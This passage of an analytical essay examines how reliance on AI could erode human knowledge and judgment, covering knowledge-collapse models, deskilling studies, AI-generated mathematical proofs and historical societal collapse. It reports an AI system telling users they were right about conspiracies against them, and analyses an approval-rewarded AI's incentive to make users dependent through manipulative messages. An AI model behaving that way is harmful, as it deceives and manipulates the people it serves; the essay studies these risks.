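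Even a much smaller effect, such as a lasting shift of two points, would be enough to decide a close election if a campaign could reach most voters. That would be a serious disruption, but the winners and losers could still agree on how to count the votes. A collapse would require people to stop trusting the count and everyone who might check it.

### Trusting sources one can't check

Few people have personally tested whether the Earth goes round the Sun, and *Thoughts on Epistemic Collapse* notes that most passengers trust aeroplanes without understanding how they fly. So people would not necessarily be wrong to trust an AI system whose reasoning they couldn't follow.

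But passengers have good reasons for their trust. Crashes are public, so an airline can't easily hide a bad safety record. Independent investigators look for the causes, and the pilots face the same danger as the passengers. A passenger can know all this without understanding aerodynamics.

People could check some AI advice. They could see whether patients recovered or a bridge stood, and a computer could check a mathematical proof whoever wrote it. Advice on how to rewrite a constitution would be harder to check, because its worst effects might take decades to appear and people would disagree about what had caused them. During an intelligence explosion, governments might have to make many such decisions before they saw the results of the first.

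A second opinion helps only if it is independent. Suppose three advisers each get one in ten yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong once in a thousand questions. If they are copies of the same AI model and always make the same mistakes, they will all be wrong once in ten, and their agreement adds nothing. Models from different companies fall in between because they often learn from similar data. A society that wanted trustworthy AI advice would therefore need advisers with different training, different owners and preferably some reason to expose one another's mistakes.

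The impression an AI system makes on its users is a poor guide to its accuracy. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes a study in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Tools for verifying the answers made people more sceptical. Such tools are one way to encourage doubt about particular claims without making people distrust everything.

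AI systems could do much of the fact-checking, and they might be the only checkers fast enough during an intelligence explosion. But people would then need a reason to trust them. Using more AI systems to check the first ones doesn't solve this problem unless people can judge at least some of the results themselves, such as whether a forecast came true or a quoted document exists. Even these simple checks take some skill, which people may lose if they stop practising.

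## How reliance on AI could weaken knowledge and judgment

People can stop solving problems themselves even if an AI system never deceives them, because someone who gets a correct answer in seconds has little reason to work it out alone. Over time this could weaken their judgment. It could also reduce what a community knows, because people who solve their own problems often leave behind work that helps others.

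### A stock of knowledge that nobody means to maintain

A programmer who fixes a rare bug benefits mainly because their own system works again. Posting the solution on a public forum may help thousands of other programmers but does little for the one who posts it. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, build a mathematical model in which shared knowledge is a by-product of people solving their own problems. They conclude that very accurate AI advice could eventually wipe out a community's general knowledge.

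In their model, a good decision needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and specific knowledge, such as what is wrong with this patient. Effort spent on learning produces both. The AI system supplies only the specific kind. In slightly simplified notation, the two kinds of knowledge follow these equations:

Y = Y₀ + ae + τ

1/X′ = 1/(X + bIe) + d

Y is how precisely a person understands their own case. It depends on what they know at the start (Y₀), their effort (e) and the accuracy of the AI's advice (τ). X is the community's stock of general knowledge now, and X′ is that stock in the next period. I is the number of people who pool what they learn, and a and b measure how much an hour of effort adds to each kind of knowledge. The last term, d, measures how fast changes in the world, such as a new disease, make old knowledge obsolete. If nobody makes any effort, X keeps shrinking.

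People decide how much effort to put into learning by weighing that effort against how much it would improve their own decisions. They ignore its effect on the community's general knowledge, because one person adds very little to what a large community knows. A careful examination of a patient is more useful to a doctor who understands the disease, so general knowledge encourages effort. But AI advice already gives the doctor most of what the examination would reveal, which leaves less reason to make the effort.

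Whether this ends in collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, which measures how strongly people respond to changes in the reward for learning. The critical value is 4, at which a 10% smaller reward cuts effort by about a third.

To see where the 4 comes from, suppose people's effort is just enough to maintain a small stock of knowledge, and then the stock halves. Maintaining what is left takes only a quarter as much effort. If the elasticity is 2, people still supply half as much effort as before, so the stock recovers. If it is 6, they supply an eighth, and the stock shrinks further.

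When the elasticity is above 4 and AI is only moderately accurate, a community can settle at a high level of knowledge or at none. A tipping point separates the two outcomes, and more accurate AI raises that point, so a smaller shock can start a collapse. Beyond a certain accuracy, the high level is no longer possible and every community ends up with no knowledge.

When the elasticity is below 4, there is no tipping point. An elasticity this low is more likely in professions with mandatory training, according to the Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the research. But the stock of collective knowledge settles at a lower level as AI improves, and it approaches zero as AI accuracy grows without limit. Steady habits of learning therefore prevent a sudden collapse but not a gradual one, which matters if an intelligence explosion makes AI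 advice extremely accurate.

### Why better advice can lead to worse decisions

Suppose a doctor has to be right about both the patient and the disease. These invented figures show how better advice could help at first and then do harm.

| | Right about the patient | Right about the disease | Right about both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 68% | 90% | 61% |
| Good AI | 95% | 85% | 81% |
| Near-perfect AI | 99% | 70% | 69% |

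Once AI advice is good, improving it adds little, because a doctor who uses it, for example, is already right about nearly every patient. But each further loss of general knowledge does more harm as less of it remains. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, people's long-run welfare rises with AI accuracy up to a point and then falls.

One proposal is to suspend AI advice until knowledge recovers, and then permanently limit its accuracy by adding random noise. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, reply that no company wants to make its own product worse and that international limits would be very hard to enforce. They put more hope in better ways of pooling what people learn, which also always help in the model behind the first proposal. However, each tenfold increase in the size of a large community raises the AI accuracy it can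 tolerate by only the same fixed amount. The kind of pooling also matters, as Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues find in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* that replacing specialised local AI systems with a single global one makes people's beliefs less accurate on at least one question.

### What the model leaves out

Kallel and El Louadi's most important objection is that AI can itself produce general knowledge. For example, AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures are available to every biologist. Acemoglu and colleagues consider this possibility and find that if AI adds a steady flow of new knowledge, the stock of general knowledge no longer falls to zero, though more accurate AI advice still reduces it.

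But they hold that flow constant while the advice improves. In an intelligence explosion, both would probably grow together, since the same systems would be advising people and doing research. Kallel and El Louadi sketch a version in which AI's contribution grows with its accuracy and the stock of knowledge can rise. This version seems closer to an intelligence explosion, and a collapse of the total stock is much less likely in it.

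It is less reassuring about people's own judgment. In the original model, everyone can use the shared stock of knowledge without studying it. Real people have to learn that knowledge, and AI advice gives them less reason to. A society could have much more knowledge on record than today even though far fewer people understood any of it.

Acemoglu and colleagues also assume that specific advice is worthless to someone who lacks general knowledge, which is often false. For example, a driver who knows nothing about a city can follow directions to the right address. If AI systems combined general and specific knowledge and told people what to do, people's decisions might stay excellent while their understanding disappeared. They would be better off than the model predicts, but they would have lost their epistemic agency without bad results to alert them to the loss.

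Nobody has measured the elasticity that the collapse depends on. Kallel and El Louadi expect it to vary widely, because licences, liability and reputation give doctors and engineers reasons to keep learning that a casual investor doesn't have. They propose estimating it from organisations that adopt AI at different times. But they define it as how strongly effort responds to AI accuracy, while Acemoglu and colleagues define it as how strongly effort responds to the reward for it. An estimate based on Kallel and El Louadi's definition therefore couldn't simply be compared with the threshold of 4.

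Kallel and El Louadi also point out that people have feared many earlier technologies. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful. Writing, printing and calculators turned out to extend human thinking, which is a reason to doubt new fears of this kind. Kallel and El Louadi accept that AI is different in an important way, because it can do the reasoning, while earlier tools mostly stored or transmitted the results.

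Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model's generations are identical and never overlap. Real communities include older people who teach younger ones, and Robbins argues that adding them to the model would change its main results.

Kallel and El Louadi say the theory predicts that AI advice will eventually get worse as the human knowledge behind it decays, but testing this prediction would not settle the matter. The prediction follows from their own sketch. In the original equations the AI's accuracy is fixed, so AI advice that stayed good for decades would not refute them.

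### Growth, stagnation and collapse on the web

*Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (Nettasinghe and Zhao, 2026) models a different danger, in which poor AI writing fills the archives that people and AI both learn from. The model tracks five quantities: the size and quality of an archive such as Wikipedia, the skill of AI models, the skill of human users, and the number of questions people ask AI. In the model, people with less skill ask more questions, and editors or reviewers keep out some of the inaccurate AI material.

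In their simulations, the outcome depends mainly on who writes the archive and how people learn.

| Main writers | Main way people learn | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People | Studying the archive | The archive and human skill both grow |
| AI | Studying the archive | Quality falls and human skill stalls |
| People | Asking AI | Human skill and quality stagnate |
| AI | Asking AI | Human skill, AI skill and quality all decline |

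Nettasinghe and Zhao report that a stricter gate prevents the collapse in the last row. But in that simulation they also raised people's rate of contribution from 0.05 to 0.25 and cut AI's from 0.5 to 0.3, so the gate may only partly explain the result.

This model and the one by Acemoglu and colleagues have nearly opposite implications. In the web model, the danger comes from inaccurate AI and better AI reduces it, whereas in the knowledge-collapse model the danger comes from accurate AI. An intelligence explosion would probably make the first problem easier to solve and the second harder.

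Nettasinghe and Zhao also fitted part of their model to Wikipedia data for the 33 months before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The coefficient for human contributions fell from 0.70 to 0.22, and the one for AI rose from almost zero to 0.96. The coefficients are not shares of the articles, and nobody checked which pages AI had written. The researchers used Wikipedia's page views as a proxy for demand for AI, so they attribute to AI any growth in new pages that happens to follow page views.

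The decline of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, is better evidence that people are sharing less knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi cite a 2024 study by Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who found that activity on the site fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with similar platforms and with places where access to ChatGPT was restricted. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a similar decline on Wikipedia, where people read and write less about topics ChatGPT covers well.

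These results show that people share less in public, as the model predicts, but not that programmers know less. Some of the missing discussions may now take place in private chats or company wikis, and programmers who save time on routine bugs may spend it on harder problems and publish the results.

### Measuring what one person loses

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, turns from communities to a single person who takes advice from an AI system that can only talk. Oberman's disempowerment index is

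Dis = V(alone) − V(with advice)

V(alone) is the value the person could have obtained at the start without AI. V(with advice) is the value they can now expect, given how much of the advice they follow.

Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between a hard task worth 1 point and an easy one worth nothing. Alone, she would always choose the hard task. If an AI always recommends the easy task and she follows its advice 30% of the time, she averages 0.7 points, and the index is 0.3. The loss here equals the share of decisions in which she follows the advice.

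The share of decisions in which a person follows an AI's advice can grow. In one of Oberman's examples, each message designed to build dependence removes 1% of the person's remaining independence, too little to notice. A person who started out fully independent would follow the advice in half of her decisions after about 70 such messages and in 90% after about 230.

Good advice makes the index negative. In a harder choice, she might average 0.6 points alone, but would average 0.9 by always following the AI's advice. If she follows it half the time, she averages 0.75, so the index is −0.15 and she is better off. But if the advice became worthless, she would average only 0.3. Oberman counts both effects by subtracting the benefit of good advice from the fall in what she can guarantee for herself. Someone can therefore gain from an adviser while becoming more vulnerable to it.

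An AI system rewarded for users' approval might have an incentive to make users dependent on it, if people who rely on it more also rate it more highly. With Oberman's figures, building dependence increases the system's total reward in conversations of 16 rounds but not 15. Frequently resetting the system's memory could remove this incentive, but users would lose the benefits of an assistant that remembers them.

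Oberman doesn't account for the loss of skill. The index always compares a person with what they could do at the start, but someone who stops practising may get worse. If the woman's own average fell from 0.6 to 0.4, bad advice would leave her with 0.2 instead of 0.3. Resetting the AI's memory wouldn't restore her ability.

### What people do in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* provides some evidence about how often AI advice goes wrong. Its researchers used AI to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for the risks that Claude would distort the user's picture of reality, make moral judgments on the user's behalf, or take over personal decisions.

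Severe risks were rare. The most common, distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. In some of these conversations, Claude told users they were right to believe in a conspiracy against them. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

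The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs or acted on them. In another 0.018%, they had done something that didn't fit their own values, such as sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. Both figures are probably underestimates, because many people wouldn't return to tell Claude they regretted something, and most of those with false beliefs went on believing them.

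Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe risks more often than to the average conversation. This fits Oberman's assumption that dependence can earn approval, and resembles the result of the experiment in which people preferred the AI model that promoted conspiracy theories. But dependence may not have caused the higher ratings, since people may just like being told they are right.

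The AI's ratings came within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so a case that the AI rated severe might have looked moderate to a person. The researchers also found that, among conversations that users rated, risky ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. The study looked at single conversations, so it couldn't show whether anyone's judgment got worse over time.

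### Tests of lost skill

Colonoscopy offers a better test of whether people lose skills. Doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can highlight suspicious spots on the screen. Researchers can measure how often the same doctors find adenomas before they start using AI and after it is taken away.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a 2025 study of 19 doctors in Poland that caused alarm. The share of examinations without AI in which the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI had become routine. However, the study compared two periods without a control group, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could also explain the drop.

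*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline. In Norway, 13 doctors performed a total of 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
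| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the first phase and the last. AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it but didn't teach them anything lasting.

The Norwegian result is fairly strong evidence against a loss as large as the Polish one. The Polish fall from 28.4% to 22.4% is equivalent to an odds ratio of about 0.73. The 95% confidence intervals for the Norwegian odds ratios are 0.79 to 1.34 for the less experienced doctors and 0.76 to 1.12 for the experienced ones, so both narrowly exclude a fall of that size. But the two studies counted different kinds of growth, and three of the less experienced Norwegian doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors did no better with AI than without it, so they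 may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. Most of the doctors also used AI for only about a hundred examinations, and years of use could have a different effect.

Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who learned with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors.

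Outside medicine, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues found in 2025 that most people who had written essays with ChatGPT couldn't quote from them afterwards. They also did worse than others when they later had to write without ChatGPT. Kallel and El Louadi call this weak evidence, since the experiment was small and short, and neuroscientists dispute what its brain measurements mean. People who barely wrote an essay may also remember little of it and still be able to write one themselves.

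These studies show that AI can reduce unaided skill, but they don't show that it usually does. Even when it does, the gain from using AI can be larger than the loss. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. A doctor whose unaided detection rate fell by six percentage points might still find more adenomas with AI than they used to find alone. The loss would hurt patients when the software failed, or when the doctor had to catch its mistakes.

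### Which comes first

In the causal chain, people first hand over decisions and then lose practice in making them. The Polish study would fit that order, since its doctors had their skills before they started using AI. Competition could also push companies to delegate decisions that their staff were still able to make.

But poor judgment could also come first. *Who's in Charge?* found that risky conversations were more common among users in distress, some of whom said they couldn't think for themselves. They may have turned to Claude because they were already struggling. People who could no longer tell real videos from forged ones might also ask an AI system to decide for them. In Nettasinghe and Zhao's model, less skilled people ask AI more questions, and relying too much on poor answers then reduces their skill further.

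Even if nobody's judgment declines, the next generation might never develop its own. Acemoglu and colleagues discuss a 2025 model by Enrique Ide in which companies automate entry-level tasks, so beginners no longer learn from experts on the job. Tests of existing staff would not reveal the problem until the experts retired. The relative fall in young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI could be an early sign of this.

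The speed of an intelligence explosion makes it more likely that people would delegate to AI before their own judgment weakened. The colonoscopy studies suggest that experienced people keep most of their skill for at least several months, and a generation takes decades to replace. People could therefore lose much of their influence while their judgment was still good. The later loss of judgment would matter mainly because fewer people would know how to do the work or notice that it was going badly, which would make the change hard to reverse.

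The order also affects what would help. Regular practice without AI could preserve people's skills if delegation comes first. But if distress or confusion comes first, practice would do little for those most at risk, who would need other people to turn to.

### Dependence and the division of labour

Relying on others is normal, and insisting on one's own judgment can be a mistake. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors diagnosing written cases scored 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors might have done better by deferring to it more often.

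*Who's in Charge?* gives the example of sailors who use satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars. They have lost a skill but can still go where they want. By this standard, losing a skill is harmful only if people need it to see the world accurately, to judge what matters to them or to act on that judgment. Someone who can't decide whether to leave a partner without asking an AI system has lost a skill of this kind.

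Oberman's index also covers how well a person would manage if the advice became bad. Someone who consults the same AI system about her health, money and marriage may have no second opinion to turn to.

Complete reliance on AI could also remove a skill from society altogether, whereas ordinary specialisation leaves it with a few people. Patients, for example, rely on doctors to find adenomas. If the doctors come to rely on AI, and their trainees never learn to work without it, there may be nobody left who can find one unaided.

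A society could pay some people to keep practising without AI, but this might harm the people they serve. In the randomised trial, an examination without AI was 14 percentage points less likely to find an adenoma. Unless doctors could practise on recordings instead, maintaining their skill would mean missing growths in some of their patients.

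## Mathematics in 2026 as a test case for human understanding

Mathematics in 2026 shows what happens when AI overtakes experts who still have all their skills. djbinder (2026) writes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that the most advanced AI systems have recently become superhuman at solving open mathematical problems. In mid-2025, their headline achievement was matching the world's best high-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

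The largest batch of AI results came on 6 October, when OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing, and reports that the release included apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems rank highest. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so AI still fails at most of the open problems people give it.

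### A counterexample that is easy to check

The Jacobian conjecture is about formulas that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Suppose such a formula always gives different outputs for two different inputs that are very close together. In 1939, Ott-Heinrich Keller asked, in effect, whether it must then give different outputs for any two different inputs.

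Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 July 2026 that the answer is no. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI model Claude Fable with work that led to the formula. The formula has three inputs and three outputs, and the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this by hand in a few minutes. Another short calculation shows that inputs close together never give the same output.

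These calculations prove that Keller's question has a negative answer, but they don't explain why such a formula exists. About 1,300 terms have to cancel exactly, far too many to arrange by adjusting coefficients at random. Other mathematicians soon found a geometric explanation. The day after the announcement, Terence Tao rewrote it in more elementary terms in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new.

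Tao starts by multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one, which gives a cubic with three roots, one from the linear factor and two from the quadratic. Someone who sees only the cubic can't tell which root came from the linear factor, so three different pairs of factors give the same product. But if the factors change only slightly, the roots move only slightly. As long as the two factors share no root, someone who knew the original pair can still tell which root came from the linear factor, so pairs that are close together give different products.

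The remaining step is to restrict the pairs so that they match ordinary three-dimensional space. Only one of the three possible kinds of restriction works. Tao can show by calculation that it works, but has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation of why. Within a day, people could explain nearly all of a result that AI had found, though Tao also used a chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm some of the calculations.

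### Checking without understanding

On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a claim from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing and checking proofs, so it is easier to check than most results.

In a Lean proof, every step must follow by fixed rules from the axioms of mathematics or from earlier results. A small program called the kernel checks each step, and it doesn't need to represent why the proof uses a particular approach. People can therefore know that a theorem is true before anyone understands its proof.

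Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. If someone's definition of "prime" included every odd number, Lean would accept an easy proof that every even number is the sum of two primes. The proof would be valid, but it wouldn't prove Goldbach's conjecture, which uses the usual definition of "prime".

The communities that maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, therefore checked more than the proof's steps. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published a day after the proof, explains why they have full confidence in it. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors, and two separate tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages, then accepted the proof, providing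 an independent check that copies of one AI model can't.

The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran a separate check at the University of Waterloo. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms and that a second kernel accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and results behind them.

Understanding has come much more slowly. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Alpöge's attempts to get a readable version from Claude ran to over 250,000 pages, so he published only the code. He admitted he hadn't yet mastered the mathematics around the argument. Two days later, Rubinstein had written a 265-page guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims but doesn't fully prove any of them.

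A mathematician who accepts the hypothesis on this basis is partly like Mr Truetemp, whose hidden thermometer gives him true beliefs about the temperature that he can't explain. She can't say why the hypothesis is true either. But she knows how Lean works, who ran the checks and what would have made them fail, so unlike Truetemp, she has good reasons for her belief.

According to Leech and colleagues, as of 10 October only 42% of the results in OpenAI's release had a complete Lean certificate, and nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for advanced mathematics.

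### How people came to understand two other proofs

The computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed their conjecture in the late 2000s. It concerns formulas that take a string of 0s and 1s and give a number between 0 and 1, with no term multiplying more than d of the bits together. They conjectured that if such a formula's value varies noticeably from one string to another, at least one bit must have a noticeable effect by itself. That effect can shrink as d grows, but no faster than a fixed power of 1/d, however long the string is.

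The conjecture matters because a quantum computer's chance of answering "yes" to a question about its data is given by a formula of this kind, with d at most twice the number of times it reads the data. The conjecture implies that an ordinary computer can estimate that chance by reading one influential bit after another until the remaining bits hardly matter. So for yes-or-no questions about random data, a quantum computer can't need exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one.

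An update to Aaronson's *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* reports that Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein retracted an earlier proof of the conjecture after Paata Ivanishvili found what looked like a fatal flaw in one step. In *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) reports that its research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, found a complete proof on the third day of a run, and the proof checker Lean accepted it.

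Blanc, Docter and colleagues (*Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, 2026) then worked out how the AI proof works and rewrote it in four main steps, with help from Anthropic's public models. They were well prepared, because they had proved a special case of the conjecture in August and the AI proof built on ideas that other people had published. Aaronson, who was not well prepared, had not yet understood the proof when he wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), where he described himself as no longer an expert on the conjecture. He believed the proof because it had a Lean certificate and these experts had gone over it.

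People misread the result despite the certificate. The proof rules out one kind of quantum advantage that Aaronson and Ambainis had never expected to exist, and it doesn't affect the best-known quantum algorithm, which factors large numbers. Yet Aaronson complains that a computer scientist told 137,000 followers on X that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead.

The second proof is about finding the cheapest set of cables to connect a network, such as a group of towns. Otakar Borůvka published a method for this in 1926, and researchers later asked whether a computer could always do it in time proportional to the size of the network, n, without making random choices. The best previous method took n × α(n) steps, where α(n) grows so slowly that it stays below 5 for any network that could exist. Closing this gap would make little practical difference, but the problem had been open for decades.

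In *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026), Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song settled the question of whether a minimum spanning tree can be found deterministically in linear time. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra. The three carefully verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it. They came to understand it in the traditional way, by working through the proof until they could present it themselves.

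In both cases, the people who can now explain the proof are specialists who trained before these AI systems existed. Such specialists can sometimes simplify an AI proof quickly. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler versions of another major AI proof within days. But such expertise isn't always enough to read a proof unaided. Dana Moshkovitz had worked for many years towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that are hard to solve even approximately. OpenAI's October release included a proof with a Lean certificate. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes messages in which Moshkovitz called the proof's central construction "alien craziness" and the paper impossible to read without AI help.

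### What mathematicians say about their role

Two days after the October release, the website Proofs and Prompts began publishing mathematicians' reactions in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Henry Wilton compared the release to a tsunami. Wilton considered open problems a resource that the community had built up over decades or centuries, because they give researchers long-term goals and a way to measure progress. Wilton expected checking and digesting all the proofs to take months, and objected that OpenAI hadn't explained how it chose the problems.

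Nicholas Williams was sad that solving problems no longer distinguishes mathematicians, but thought that they still have to decide which conjectures are worth making and that the goal must always be human understanding. Roman Sauer thought it a mistake to retreat to whatever currently seems human about mathematics, because that would leave people with a shrinking role. Sauer wants mathematicians to radically expand their idea of their job instead. Sauer had often relied on a trick that replaces one kind of geometric object with another, and was stunned to find it in AI solutions to two very different problems.

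Although the Unique Games paper frustrated Moshkovitz, she could imagine a future that would be "heavenly" for people with creative ideas that AI could help check and carry out. These were first impressions, and some will probably change as people work with the new results.

The Association for Human Mathematics protested that mathematicians hadn't asked for OpenAI's work. Aaronson rejected this complaint but also wanted to keep human understanding central. He argued that people who understood the ideas in all 372 results could use them to do new things, some of them practical. He acknowledged that this argument fails if people are happy to let AI understand and apply the ideas too. A stronger reason to want human understanding is that people value it for itself, as many mathematicians do.

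djbinder compares mathematicians with professional Go players, who kept competing with one another after a computer program beat the best of them. Go players can start a new game every day, but a theorem stays proved. Mathematicians could still look for their own proofs of known results, but they would no longer be the first to learn whether a famous conjecture is true.

The effect on beginners may matter most in the long run. Henry Bradford worries that talented young people will no longer have a reason to spend years learning the craft. If they don't, eventually few people will have the background that allowed Blanc and colleagues to explain an AI proof so quickly. In *TCS, AI, and the Adults in the Room*, Canonne (2026) argues that senior researchers have a duty to help younger ones through this change, and should start by working out why society pays for their field. If it pays mainly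 to have open problems solved, AI now does much of that work, whereas teaching people to think mathematically would still need human students.

### Why other fields may be different

Mathematicians have lost much of their influence over what gets discovered and when, but they have kept more control over what counts as proved. The Lean and Mathlib communities judged the Riemann proof by criteria that a mathematician had published eight days before the proof appeared, and they could have rejected it whatever Anthropic said. They therefore kept a good deal of epistemic agency in the broad sense, which includes influence over what a community accepts as evidence.

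Individuals also kept revising their own beliefs for good reasons. Aaronson had been 97% confident of P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. He went down to 95% when AI refuted a related assumption and back up to 96% when AI proved a related conjecture. Other experts had to change their minds much more. The number of steps needed to multiply two n × n grids of numbers grows roughly as n^ω. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that some colleagues were extremely confident that ω is 2. OpenAI proved in November that it is exactly 9/4.

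Mathematics in 2026 is evidence against the idea that people must lose their judgment as soon as AI can out-think them. But mathematical proofs can be checked easily and decisively. A government that asked an AI system to design a tax reform would have nothing like the proof checker Lean to test the answer. People disagree about what a good tax system is, so they couldn't agree on a statement to check. The effects of the reform would be slow to appear and hard to trace. Many people would also have a financial reason to mislead others about the results.

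In ethics, a program could check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but most serious disagreements are about the premises. Lean could confirm, for example, that under a certain voting system no candidate can lose by gaining votes, but not how much that matters compared with keeping the system simple. Much of science is between mathematics and ethics. A large trial can settle whether a drug works, but it may take years, and in an intelligence explosion AI systems could propose new drugs much faster than doctors could test them.

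Mathematics was also unusually well prepared, because volunteers had spent years building Mathlib and vetting its definitions before anyone needed them to check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If a field had to build such a library during an intelligence explosion, its researchers might let AI systems write the definitions as well as the proofs, and people could then be certain that a statement was proved without being sure what it meant.

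## How social order could break down

In the last step of the causal chain, institutions such as power grids, hospitals and police forces fail and people can't restore them. Mathematicians could take weeks to understand an AI proof because nothing stopped working in the meantime, but these institutions have to work every day. AI has never caused a society to collapse, so the evidence has to come from older collapses and from reasoning about what would be different now.

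### What breaks and what survives

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, the archaeologist Tainter (1988) defines collapse as a significant loss, within a few decades, of an established level of social and political complexity. Complexity includes how many specialised jobs a society has, how large a territory one government controls, and how much trade and information passes between the parts. A society can collapse in this sense and still feed its people, so some of Tainter's cases are milder than a lasting loss of order and basic supplies.

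Central control breaks down first. Provinces rebel, tax revenue often falls, and the army may become ineffective. After the collapse, trade shrinks, literacy declines and the population usually drops sharply. Small states replace the large one and often fight each other. Lawlessness may last for a while, but order eventually returns on a smaller scale, partly because complex societies often consist of villages, ethnic groups or older states that once governed themselves and can do so again.

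Services can fail within weeks. Tainter quotes a witness who found Istanbul "a city that was dead" when Turkish authority broke down in 1918. The electricity was unreliable, the water was unsafe and corpses lay in the streets. Much of the police force had turned to blackmail in place of pay. All this happened in about three weeks. Istanbul later recovered, so it is hard to tell from the first weeks of a breakdown whether it will last.

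Middleton (2024), in *Collapse Studies in Archaeology from 2012 to 2023*, reports that archaeologists have become more sceptical of apocalyptic accounts in which a whole people vanishes. Sharratt (2023) finds that the evidence contradicts such accounts, but warns that too much emphasis on continuity hides how much the aftermath of collapse varied.

Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge, analysed more than 400 collapses from the past 5,000 years, according to ZME Science's *Self-termination is most likely*. The abstract of his talk, NDIAS's *EHUM Talk* (2023), states that collapses have usually been good for most people. For example, a farmer who grew his own food might have gained when the state that taxed him disappeared.

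Kemp and Tainter both expect a modern collapse to be much worse than earlier ones. Most people in industrial countries can't produce their own food, and Tainter thinks a collapse there would almost certainly cause an overwhelming loss of life. Kemp also finds that more democratic societies tend to be more resilient, according to Penguin Random House's summary of his book *Goliath's Curse*. If so, people who lost their influence over government might also lose some of their protection against collapse.

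### Why a shock is rarely enough

Roman (2023) argues in *Theories and Models* that societies had usually survived many earthquakes, invasions or class conflicts before the one that supposedly destroyed them. The Minoans had lived through earlier earthquakes, and Rome through earlier attacks on its frontier. Popular explanations that attribute collapse to such events therefore also need to show why the society had become fragile.

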